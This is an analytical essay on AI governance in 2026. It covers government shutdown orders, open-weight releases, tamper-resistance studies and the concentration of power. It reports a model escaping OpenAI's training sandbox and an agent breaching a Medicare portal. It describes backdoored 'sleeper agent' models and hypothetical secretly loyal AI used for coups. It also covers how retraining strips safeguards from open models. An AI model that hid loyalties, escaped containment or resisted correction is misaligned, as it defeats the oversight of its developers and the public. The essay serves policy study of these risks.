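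Rozenshtein describes the suspicion that the order was part of a campaign to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. An administration official told Axios the reason was that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Voters had little basis for judging which explanation was right, since the government did not publish the evidence behind its decision.

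Informal pressure is even harder to check, because a court has no order to review when a company gives way after a phone call. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the president's voluntary process for sharing models before release. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a licensing regime in all but name.

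These are reasons to write better laws more than to leave governments without power. The AI Kill Switch Act would be an improvement because it defines incidents, requires a report to Congress and provides a route to court. But the Secretary alone would determine whether an incident had occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the government act in light of a third party's assessment, which the bill does not require. The bill would also exempt from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit. Some secrecy is sensible, because a submission may describe an unfixed weakness. A published summary of each order and the reasons for it would let the public judge the decision without revealing such weaknesses.

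The power to have individual accounts suspended needs particular care because an official might use it to silence a critic, even with the limits on it. A covered company would have to be able to cut off a user whom the Secretary had identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or merely the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order this only after an incident, and only if it was proportionate.

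S. 2938, the Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, would require the Department of Energy's testing programme to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill would not itself allow the government to nationalise anything, but it would let the department demand a developer's code and model weights for testing.

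Nationalisation would make regulatory reach almost complete, because officials would run the model instead of relying on a company to inform or obey them. It would also remove a source of independent criticism. In June 2026 Anthropic could dispute the government's account, test officials' claims on other models and publish the results. If a ministry owned the model, the public would have to rely on courts, legislators and journalists, who might know less about the model than Anthropic did about Fable.

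## Is releasing a model's weights a loss of control?

A government can stop a hosted model by ordering the company that runs it to shut it down. After a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people and companies may run copies that the developer cannot switch off.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August 2025 it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in it, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file but could not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

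### What a developer gives up and what it keeps

Once other people have the weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, withdraw access, force an update or shut down copies on machines it does not control. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it.

The developer still chooses what to release and when, including any later models. It can hold back its most capable version or release a model in stages. The Chinese developer Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

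A developer can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. The licence gives the developer a legal claim against anyone who breaks its terms, but the developer first has to find them. People who modify a model and upload the new version often drop the original restrictions. Developers can hide identifying marks in the weights to help trace such versions, although a determined person can remove the marks.

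Some developers give up these powers for commercial reasons. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that other companies could then run K3 on their own machines, and that the model could spread much further than Moonshot's servers allowed.

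### What downloaders gain and governments lose

People who download a model can run it without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own language or profession, and keep using it after the developer loses interest. Researchers can examine its internal workings, which a hosted service normally hides. Security teams can use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and no supplier can cut off their access during an attack. By contrast, the companies using Anthropic's Mythos 5 for defensive work in June 2026 lost access within hours of the US government's order.

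Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes several groups that own the models they use. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, training data and code.

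These are real gains in control, but the first two involve small, specialised models that few people would want to restrict. The largest open models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so it is mostly companies, universities and governments that gain direct control of them. Others benefit indirectly when one of these organisations offers a service. Misuse can spread in the same way. An ordinary user may be unable to retrain a frontier model, but a professional team can remove its safeguards once and publish the result for everyone.

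When a developer releases a model's weights, governments lose the single company that could answer their questions and carry out their orders. Police can ask the developer of a hosted model for records of an attacker's use, but if the attacker runs a downloaded copy, only the attacker may have any. A rule that AI-generated images must carry a hidden label is also much harder to enforce, because whoever runs an open model can remove the labelling.

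After a model's weights are released, governments can still regulate the cloud companies that host it for paying customers and the websites that distribute the files. They can also prosecute people who use the model to commit crimes. Governments deal with ordinary software in a similar way. These measures work best against large businesses with a local office and do little about a copy on a private server abroad.

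### Theft and release

If thieves copy a company's weights and post them on the internet, strangers all over the world will have the model by the next morning, and the company can't get it back. The same is true if the company posts the weights itself.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier models, would treat the theft of a model's weights differently from their release. Theft would be a critical safety incident even if nobody came to harm, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" to a model, provided the change calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a report on the model, including the results of its risk assessments, before or when it released the weights.

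A release differs from a theft in that the developer consents to it, and there are sound reasons to think this matters. A theft reveals a weakness in the company's security that could also let someone steal the next model. Thieves may take an unfinished model that has no safeguards yet, whereas a company that plans a release has time to test the model and remove dangerous abilities. Thieves may also keep their copy secret, leaving defenders unaware of the threat. A confidential incident report can tell officials about a theft they would otherwise not know of, but they don't need one to learn about a public release.

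However, these reasons concern preparation and publicity, which usually, but not always, accompany consent. A company can release a model carelessly after a week of testing. A release will also usually put the model in far more hands than a theft would, including those of people who could never have stolen it. A landowner who deliberately breaches a dam still floods the neighbours' houses. Similarly, a developer can consent to losing its own control, but not on behalf of people who might suffer from what others do with the model.

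Consent therefore justifies different reporting rules, but not a lighter examination of the danger. The FRONTIER Act requires an examination, and the largest developers would also have outside assessors. The Act's weakness is that a developer could publish its risk report at the same time as the weights, so officials couldn't read it in time to object. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government asks companies to give it access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before wider release, but participation is voluntary.

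S. 2938, the Senate bill that would create a federal testing programme, defines "deploy" as providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", which includes releasing it as open source. A developer that refused to take part in the testing programme could not legally deploy a system. "Custody" usefully describes who holds the model without implying that a change of holder is good or bad. Release alone would not meet the bill's definition of loss of control, because every alternative in that definition requires the AI system itself to misbehave.

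### Why shutdown duties stop at the download

In 2024, California legislators had to decide whether a developer should be responsible for shutting down copies of a model it had given away. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The duty covered only the training of a model and any copies or modified versions that the developer controlled, not copies in other people's hands. A broader duty would have amounted to a ban on open release, because no developer could have met it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

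The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 has a similar effect. It covers only companies that run a model and offer it to others as a service, so it does not apply to a developer that only publishes weights.

Representative Ted Lieu explained the omission in a television interview on 6 August. According to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, he called open weights "a difficult problem" because people take the models once they are online and change them however they want, so there is little point in working with the company on a fix. He did not rule out including open-weight models in an "alert system" later. His other reason for dealing with hosted models first was that advanced closed models were already hacking other companies without authorisation.

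A duty that applies only while a developer has control sensibly avoids requiring the impossible, but it also rewards the developer for giving up control. A company that found shutdown equipment too expensive could publish its weights, close its own service and no longer have the duty. Few companies would do this, because the bill applies only to those with large revenues from the model, and closing the service would cost them much of that income. A developer that both hosts a model and publishes its weights, as Moonshot does, would still need to be able to stop its own service if it met the revenue test.

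The bill could also apply to some downloaded copies. If a large cloud company hosted an open model and earned enough from it, the cloud company would be the covered business, no matter who trained the model. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how companies make weights available, so it could narrow or widen this coverage without a new law.

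Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would normally extend to any version that someone had made by retraining the model or merging it with another, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The order would therefore be most useful before publication, when it could still keep the weights private.

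### The EU's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. In that case, they have much the same duties as developers of comparable closed models. They must evaluate the model, test it against deliberate misuse, track and report serious incidents, and protect it from attackers.

Publishing the weights makes some of these duties harder to perform and ends others. A developer can test an open model thoroughly before release, but afterwards the developer will learn of most incidents only if someone reports them. The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to guard the weights against theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. The Code also drops this duty for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain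 little. Like the FRONTIER Act, the Code treats a leak as a danger to prevent, but lets the developer decide whether to release the weights after assessing the risks.

Under European rules, a company that downloads a model and significantly changes its general abilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the new version, with a provider's duties, so the European Commission can deal with it directly. This is a sensible way to restore some regulatory control over released weights, though it depends on the modifier being identifiable and having something to lose in Europe. The Commission's power to have a model recalled is limited in the same way, because it can get a file taken off a website but not off the computers of people it doesn't know about.

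### Do safeguards survive a download?

A developer would keep some control over every copy of a model if the safeguards trained into its weights lasted. It could train the model to refuse to help with weapons, publish it, and rely on every copy to keep refusing. Researchers have tested whether safeguards last by modifying open models and checking what remains.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification. Five of the models had extra protections that other researchers had designed to resist tampering. The team counted a modification as successful only if the model became more willing to answer harmful requests and kept most of its general ability, because a compliant model that has lost its knowledge poses little threat. For every model, at least one modification succeeded. Each model's worst result was above 0.74 on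 a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more harmful answers, while its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth.

Teaching a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so preventing the model from learning it is a more promising approach. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the available text and others on a version without documents on potentially dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

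The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with a question, and none of the defences the team tested stopped an attacker who both supplied the information and retrained the model.

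Biology models, which work with proteins instead of text, provide similar evidence. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks. Restoring the lost ability was harder in larger models, which is encouraging because the worry is mostly about large ones.

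But in October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the models from *Deep Ignorance* in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or even reverse. They limit this conclusion to their own runs, which involved much less retraining than the original study. Still, the result means the 10,000 steps in the earlier study are not a guaranteed minimum.

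Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering could work for hacking, the danger behind most of the alarms of 2026. A model that helps a company find flaws in its software needs much the same knowledge as one that helps a criminal exploit them. Casper and colleagues note that an attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make that retraining burdensome. A developer deciding whether to publish a model should therefore judge it by what a skilled and well-funded downloader could turn it into. Casper and Mindermann warn that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights are released, even with safeguards.

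### A lead of a few months

The stakes of releasing weights depend partly on how capable open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In September, Mozilla estimated the typical delay at a little over four months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Estimates in 2025 ranged from six to twelve months.

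These figures describe general ability, and the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. They also compare only released models, so they leave out any that the leading laboratories keep for internal use.

A developer can keep its own model closed indefinitely, but it has only a few months before someone else releases a comparable open one. Control over a closed model, whether held by the developer or by a government that controls the developer, therefore limits access to those capabilities only temporarily. By September, according to Mozilla's figures, an open model was within two points of Fable 5 on a widely used index and cost 30% as much. The US order had taken Fable 5 offline in June. A delay of a few months can still be very valuable if defenders use it to repair software.

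The arrival of Kimi K3 in July revived a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese open models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that these models were gaining users abroad. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Dean Ball argued that a world dominated by open weights could become "a dystopian hellscape". He is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models.

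Officials had several options short of a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting, lists limits on government purchases, security warnings, and placing Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence before using their technology. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, describes an earlier proposal for an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' safety and accepted liability for security incidents. The government adopted none of these earlier plans because some officials feared that too much regulation would hold back innovation.

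The hosting proposal would have replaced the missing developer with a company that American officials could reach, but it would have done nothing about private copies. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had defended the order against Fable, objected to restrictions for another reason, warning that the leading closed laboratories were trying to use the government to eliminate open competitors.

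*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation. The American response consisted instead of purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation, and support for domestic open models. This is roughly what one would expect if a government can influence who uses a model but cannot withdraw it.

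### Whose loss is it?

People who regard release as a loss of control emphasise that it can't be undone, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later. If a serious danger comes to light a year after release, the developer can do no more about most copies than anyone else can, even though it knows the model best. And even if each release looks harmless beside what is already available, a series of them can make the world considerably more dangerous.

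Supporters of release answer that control has moved to the people who run the copies, which can be better than leaving it with a few companies. They also find it odd to call a decision a loss when the developer made it freely and got what it wanted. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds "no substantial evidence" that open release worsens loss-of-control risks, so it leaves them out of its list of dangers that release makes worse. Z.AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the public record of 2026 gives it some support. The model that escaped OpenAI's sandbox and the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal were each running inside the company that built it.

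That record is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The most capable models are closed, so they are the most likely to do something alarming first. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and nobody keeps such records for all the copies of an open model. A similar incident involving a downloaded copy might never become public, and if it did, people might not connect it with the model.

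For the developer, a deliberate release is best described as giving control away. It becomes a loss only if the developer later wants to act and cannot. In Chin and colleagues' account, an entity has control only if it can reset its goals as well as reach them. Moonshot wanted K3 to spread, and publishing the weights serves that goal. If Moonshot discovered a dangerous flaw and wanted to stop the spread, it would have no way to do so. It would lack control even though it had chosen to release the weights.

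When a model's weights are released, a government loses some of its power to regulate the model but gains some power as a user. The country where the developer is based loses the most, because a single order there could have stopped a hosted model everywhere. Smaller countries already had little of that power, as Australia found after the Medicare breach. A country that runs an open model on its own servers no longer has to worry that a foreign company or government will switch it off. It still can't stop criminals abroad from using the same model against its hospitals, and if its defences are weak, that could matter more than its new independence.

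How releasing a model's weights affects societal control depends on the model. If the model is well behind the frontier, or people already know how to handle its dangers, release probably increases the public's control, because more institutions can inspect the model, more communities can adapt it, and people depend less on a few suppliers. If the model gives many people a new way to cause mass harm, release takes away a choice the public might later want, because no parliament or court could reverse the release.

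People who argue that release spreads control also overlook who makes the decision. One company decides for everyone who will have to live with the result, usually without needing any public body's agreement. If openness is valuable because it gives more people a say, they should have some say in releases that nobody can take back. A short waiting period between publishing the risk assessment and releasing the weights would give them that opportunity. It would apply only to the most capable models, so most open models would be unaffected.

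## Can it be a harm for a few companies to keep control?

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still stop the model, but it also decides alone what the model does. When a few companies or people decide this for all the most capable AI systems, control is concentrated. Critics object to such concentration even if every system does exactly what its developer wants. Their argument has four steps:

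1. Capable AI gives power to whoever directs it.
2. If developers keep firm control of their models, that power goes to the few people who run the leading companies.
3. The public cannot reliably check how those people use it, or remove them.
4. A company can therefore control its AI perfectly while society loses control of something that matters.

The facts only partly support the two middle steps. Three companies dominate the sale of language-model services to businesses, but they compete with one another, and the best open models are only a few months behind. The US government can also overrule the companies, as it did when it forced Fable 5 offline within about a day. But the law it used may not have allowed this, and the public had no part in the decision.

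People who accept the argument have different harms in mind. Some fear that the people in charge will use AI to seize power. Others object to unaccountable power even when trustworthy people hold it, or worry about depending on a few suppliers.

### Taking over with obedient AI

A coup usually needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in established democracies.

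A head of state could seize full control by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Military robots would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI officials would not leak the plan. Afterwards, AI workers could keep the power stations running through a general strike, so the ruler would not need popular support. In gradual disempowerment, power also stops depending on people, but here someone exploits that change on purpose.

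The head of an AI company could instead build models with a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive who tells the company's AI systems to make the next generation loyal to the chief executive alone. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually an army buys one of them. The models pass every test because they behave properly until it is time for the coup. Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. It would be much harder to build models that passed a loyalty down through several generations and recognised the right moment for a coup.

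A few people could keep the best models for themselves. If AI systems become better than human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, whoever has sole use of them has an advantage over everyone else, including the courts and the army. Executives could restrict access for a respectable reason, such as security, and only later use their own access for something else.

No army has yet replaced its soldiers with AI, so these are warnings about what could happen. A plotter would also take a large risk. To carry out the coup, the AI would need the means to seize power, and the plotter would have to keep other people from watching it. If the AI turned out to have aims of its own, nobody would be well placed to stop it, and the plotter could lose control along with everyone else.

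The secret loyalty also shows that the term "developer control" is ambiguous. The chief executive in the example controls the model completely, but the board, the engineers and the shareholders do not, although they are also part of the developer. A safety test that checks only whether "the company" can steer the model would not detect this difference.

### Power in good hands

Even if none of this happens, and the people who run AI companies are decent and careful, their power might still be a problem. The philosopher Philip Pettit has given the best-known account of why. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning as it pleases, without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions, even if it never does so. A slave with a kind master may live undisturbed for years, but the master could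 stop being kind at any time, and the slave has to keep the master pleased.

On this account, whether a power dominates people depends on whether they can contest it. A fair tax law interferes with everyone but does not dominate them, because they can challenge it in court and vote to change it.

A company with a widely used model could change what the model tells people, raise its price or refuse to serve a country. Users who can switch to an equally good rival don't have to accept these decisions, so competition reduces domination. But switching does not help with decisions that affect everyone, such as how fast to build more capable models. A person who has never used a chatbot can still lose a job to one, or be in a hospital that an escaped model attacks.

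Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 were of this kind. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering and escaped from a restricted training environment on the 20th. The pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access.

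Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks as a precaution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

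Both decisions look sensible, and many people who worry about AI welcomed them. But nobody outside the companies could have required either one, extended it, or checked that it was real. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to later stages. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham, and outsiders have to rely on that.

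People outside the companies may also want something quite different. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement. Other people have reason to want no delay at all. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls the death of Amodei's father from an illness that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is right, even a short delay would mean that some patients die who could have been cured, and those patients have no say in the decision.

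Companies often make private decisions with public effects. A drug company can postpone a medicine without being called a tyrant, but it works under a regulator that decides what counts as safe enough and can demand the evidence. Anthropic, by contrast, set its own standard for starting the next training run and will decide when it has met it. In a Fortune (2026) interview about the companies' pauses, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

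Amodei (2026) largely agrees, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, notes that the waiting period Amodei wants in law is 60 to 90 days, far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. A company in a race might reasonably accept a long wait only if its rivals had to wait too, but until Congress acts, Anthropic decides how long it waits.

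### Is control over others a good thing?

In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) disputes the assumption in most writing on loss of control that more control is better. According to Chin and colleagues' summary, he argues that self-control is usually good but control over other people is not, with slavery as the extreme case. Nyholm is mainly concerned with robots that resemble people. Wanting complete command of such a robot could be objectionable because of what it represents, even if the robot feels nothing. Control over an AI system that works as an extension of its user would be closer to self-control, and so might be admirable.

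Martin Vacek (2023), in *Two remarks on the new AI control problem*, answers that people need considerable control of an AI system, not complete control. Vacek also denies that control over another person is always wrong. In some relationships, one party has a good deal of control over another because it is responsible for what the other does, and most people see nothing wrong with this.

Neither philosopher was writing about market power, but their exchange is useful here. When a company tunes a news feed, it controls software and, through it, influences what millions of people read. Controlling the software is ordinary engineering, but influencing the readers is control over others, which needs the justification that Nyholm asks for. Vacek's reply suggests a possible justification: the company is entitled to considerable control over its model because it is answerable for what the model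 does. A company that answers to nobody does not have this justification.

### Depending on a few suppliers

A hospital that has rebuilt its work around one company's model depends on that company's prices, rules and survival. Even a company that is doing well can run short of computing capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model had strained its capacity. This did little harm because customers could go elsewhere. The harm would have been greater if the other suppliers had run short in the same month, or if there had been no others.

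Dependence also gives a supplier bargaining power. A company that is the only source of a model its customers need can demand exclusive contracts, or give its own products better access to the model than its customers' products get. It can do this without ill will or a plan to seize power, and much of this behavior is familiar from railway and electricity monopolies.

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, lists the erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" separately from loss of control. This makes sense because an engineer can fix a model that ignores its instructions, but not a market with too few sellers.

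However, the entry would be hard to apply. Its three items are joined by "and", so on a literal reading all three would have to suffer at once. The bill also relies on testing, and while laboratory tests can show whether a model deceives its testers, its effect on competition depends on who owns it, what it costs and what else is for sale. A later part of the bill does slightly better by requiring the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan that evaluates, among other things, whether the tested systems could threaten economic competition. A competition authority with access to contracts and prices would be better equipped to find out.

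### Do warnings of catastrophe help the leading firms?

Some critics suspect that talk of losing control helps the companies that already have it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the economic, political and material conditions on which the predicted futures depend. They describe one that explicitly addressed the interests and power of the big technology companies. In their view, powerful companies promote stories about superhuman AI to raise their own value, and these stories draw attention away from present problems such as monopoly and dependence on private infrastructure.

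Others have made this charge against Anthropic specifically. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the company's work on defence, cybersecurity and public policy as a way to build a story about AI safety that strengthens its market position. Kahn (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the company's call for a global way to slow AI is genuine.

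The companies do have something to gain. According to Kahn, Anthropic was on course in August for $65 billion in annual revenue. Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so looking cautious apparently did not frighten investors.

Still, the review by Bareis and colleagues concerns what researchers left out of their papers, which is poor evidence of what companies intend. Bareis and colleagues also collected the papers in September 2024 and treated AI beyond human control as mostly speculation. Since then, models have escaped from OpenAI's test environments and an agent has broken into a government website. Those events are far less serious than human extinction, but developers can evidently lose control of their models.

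A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits, so it is more informative to look at whom the resulting rules would burden. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large developers, which spares small rivals. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted gentle regulation would more likely ask for a federal limit on what states can require. Restrictions on publishing model weights, however, could remove competitors without burdening a company whose models are closed, so such a company's arguments for them deserve more suspicion.

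### Why fewer holders might be safer

There is a serious case for leaving the most capable AI with a few companies, partly because rules would be easier to enforce. A regulator can get to know five companies well, but not five thousand. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators the same access as employees would be practical at a handful of developers but unworkable if every large business trained its own frontier model. Governments also need someone they can send an order to.

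Security is also easier when few companies hold a model's weights. Every additional holder adds buildings, staff and passwords to protect. Because a thief needs only one copy, the weights are no safer than they are with the least secure holder.

Wide access spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. If one person in a million would use a model to start an epidemic, a billion people with unrestricted access would include about a thousand who would do so, while a group of a thousand would probably include none. A company that hosts its model can refuse dangerous requests and report the people who make them.

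A slowdown is also easier to coordinate among a few companies, which can negotiate in one room and watch one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading companies as caught in a situation where all might be better off if all slowed down, but each gains by carrying on while the others wait, and loses by waiting alone. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September about the possibility of a joint voluntary pause with rivals. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Those treaties were possible partly because so few countries had the missiles.

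A company with a large lead also has time to be careful. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one careful company were two years ahead, it could spend a year on safety and still be first. Amodei adds that a leading company has more influence on the rest of the industry, because rivals copy practices that attract staff and customers.

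The record so far gives this case only moderate support. There are few companies, but when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026, they decided separately, at different times and for different reasons. The companies also do not all answer to the same government. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an agreement among American companies would gain them limited time. A large lead does not guarantee that a company will be careful, and Davidson and colleagues worry about a company so far ahead that it no longer fears its rivals.

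### Resilience and wide access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the opposite approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open weights, to nuclear nonproliferation. They expect these attempts to fail because many people know how to build capable models and the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. Open models trailed closed ones by only a short time in 2026, which supports this prediction.

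They also think that limiting access makes society more fragile. If thousands of products run on the same model, a single flaw affects all of them, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s, when most computers ran Windows. They propose resilience instead, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

Many of the best defences do not depend on controlling the model. A model that writes a polite email asking someone to open an attachment lacks the information to distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud. The recipient's mail filter has more information. Wide access to capable AI helps because the people who maintain filters, banks and power grids can use it to find weaknesses before attackers do.

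Resilience works best against harms that are frequent and survivable. Society has become fairly good at dealing with email fraud because it has had millions of chances to learn. It would have fewer chances with an engineered epidemic, and the first could kill a great many people. Defenders can prepare for one, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and what they buy. But if a new ability spreads in months and the defences take years, wide access lets attackers use it before the defences are ready.

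For AI that can hack, the argument over whether to limit access to a few or open it widely is partly about timing. A developer could start with a few trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and widen access in stages as defenders repair their software. That seems better than permanent secrecy or immediate release, but it also lets the company decide which hospitals, banks and countries get protection first.

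The case for letting only a few companies control AI is strong for abilities that could cause mass death and weaker for everything else. Even where it is strong, it does not answer the objection about accountability. Few companies run nuclear power stations, and inspectors can still enter the stations and shut them down. People who want few AI developers should therefore want more outside power over them, since each developer would matter more.

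### What the companies promise

AI companies have recognised that they could themselves be the danger. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic has a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. In the January 2026 version, the company asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have always needed, and to refuse to help them even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power fairly and openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can check that power.

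This directly answers the worry about AI soldiers and officials who never refuse. But Anthropic writes the constitution, can rewrite it, and trains Claude on it. In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even if the company's official processes have gone badly wrong. Claude may stop helping in that case, but the people responsible could then train a version that helps.

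Anthropic's reason for this limit is that a model able to block its developer's bad decisions could also block good ones, including a decision to correct a fault in the model. The developer would then lose control of the model, and if the model's judgement were poor, everyone would be worse off. Refusal is a more modest check. But a model that refused an executive's order to help with a coup would still be acting against an instruction from its designers, which is one way an AI system can be out of control under S. 2938.

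Companies have paid less attention to the subject in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, but it had no category for abuse by the company's own leaders.

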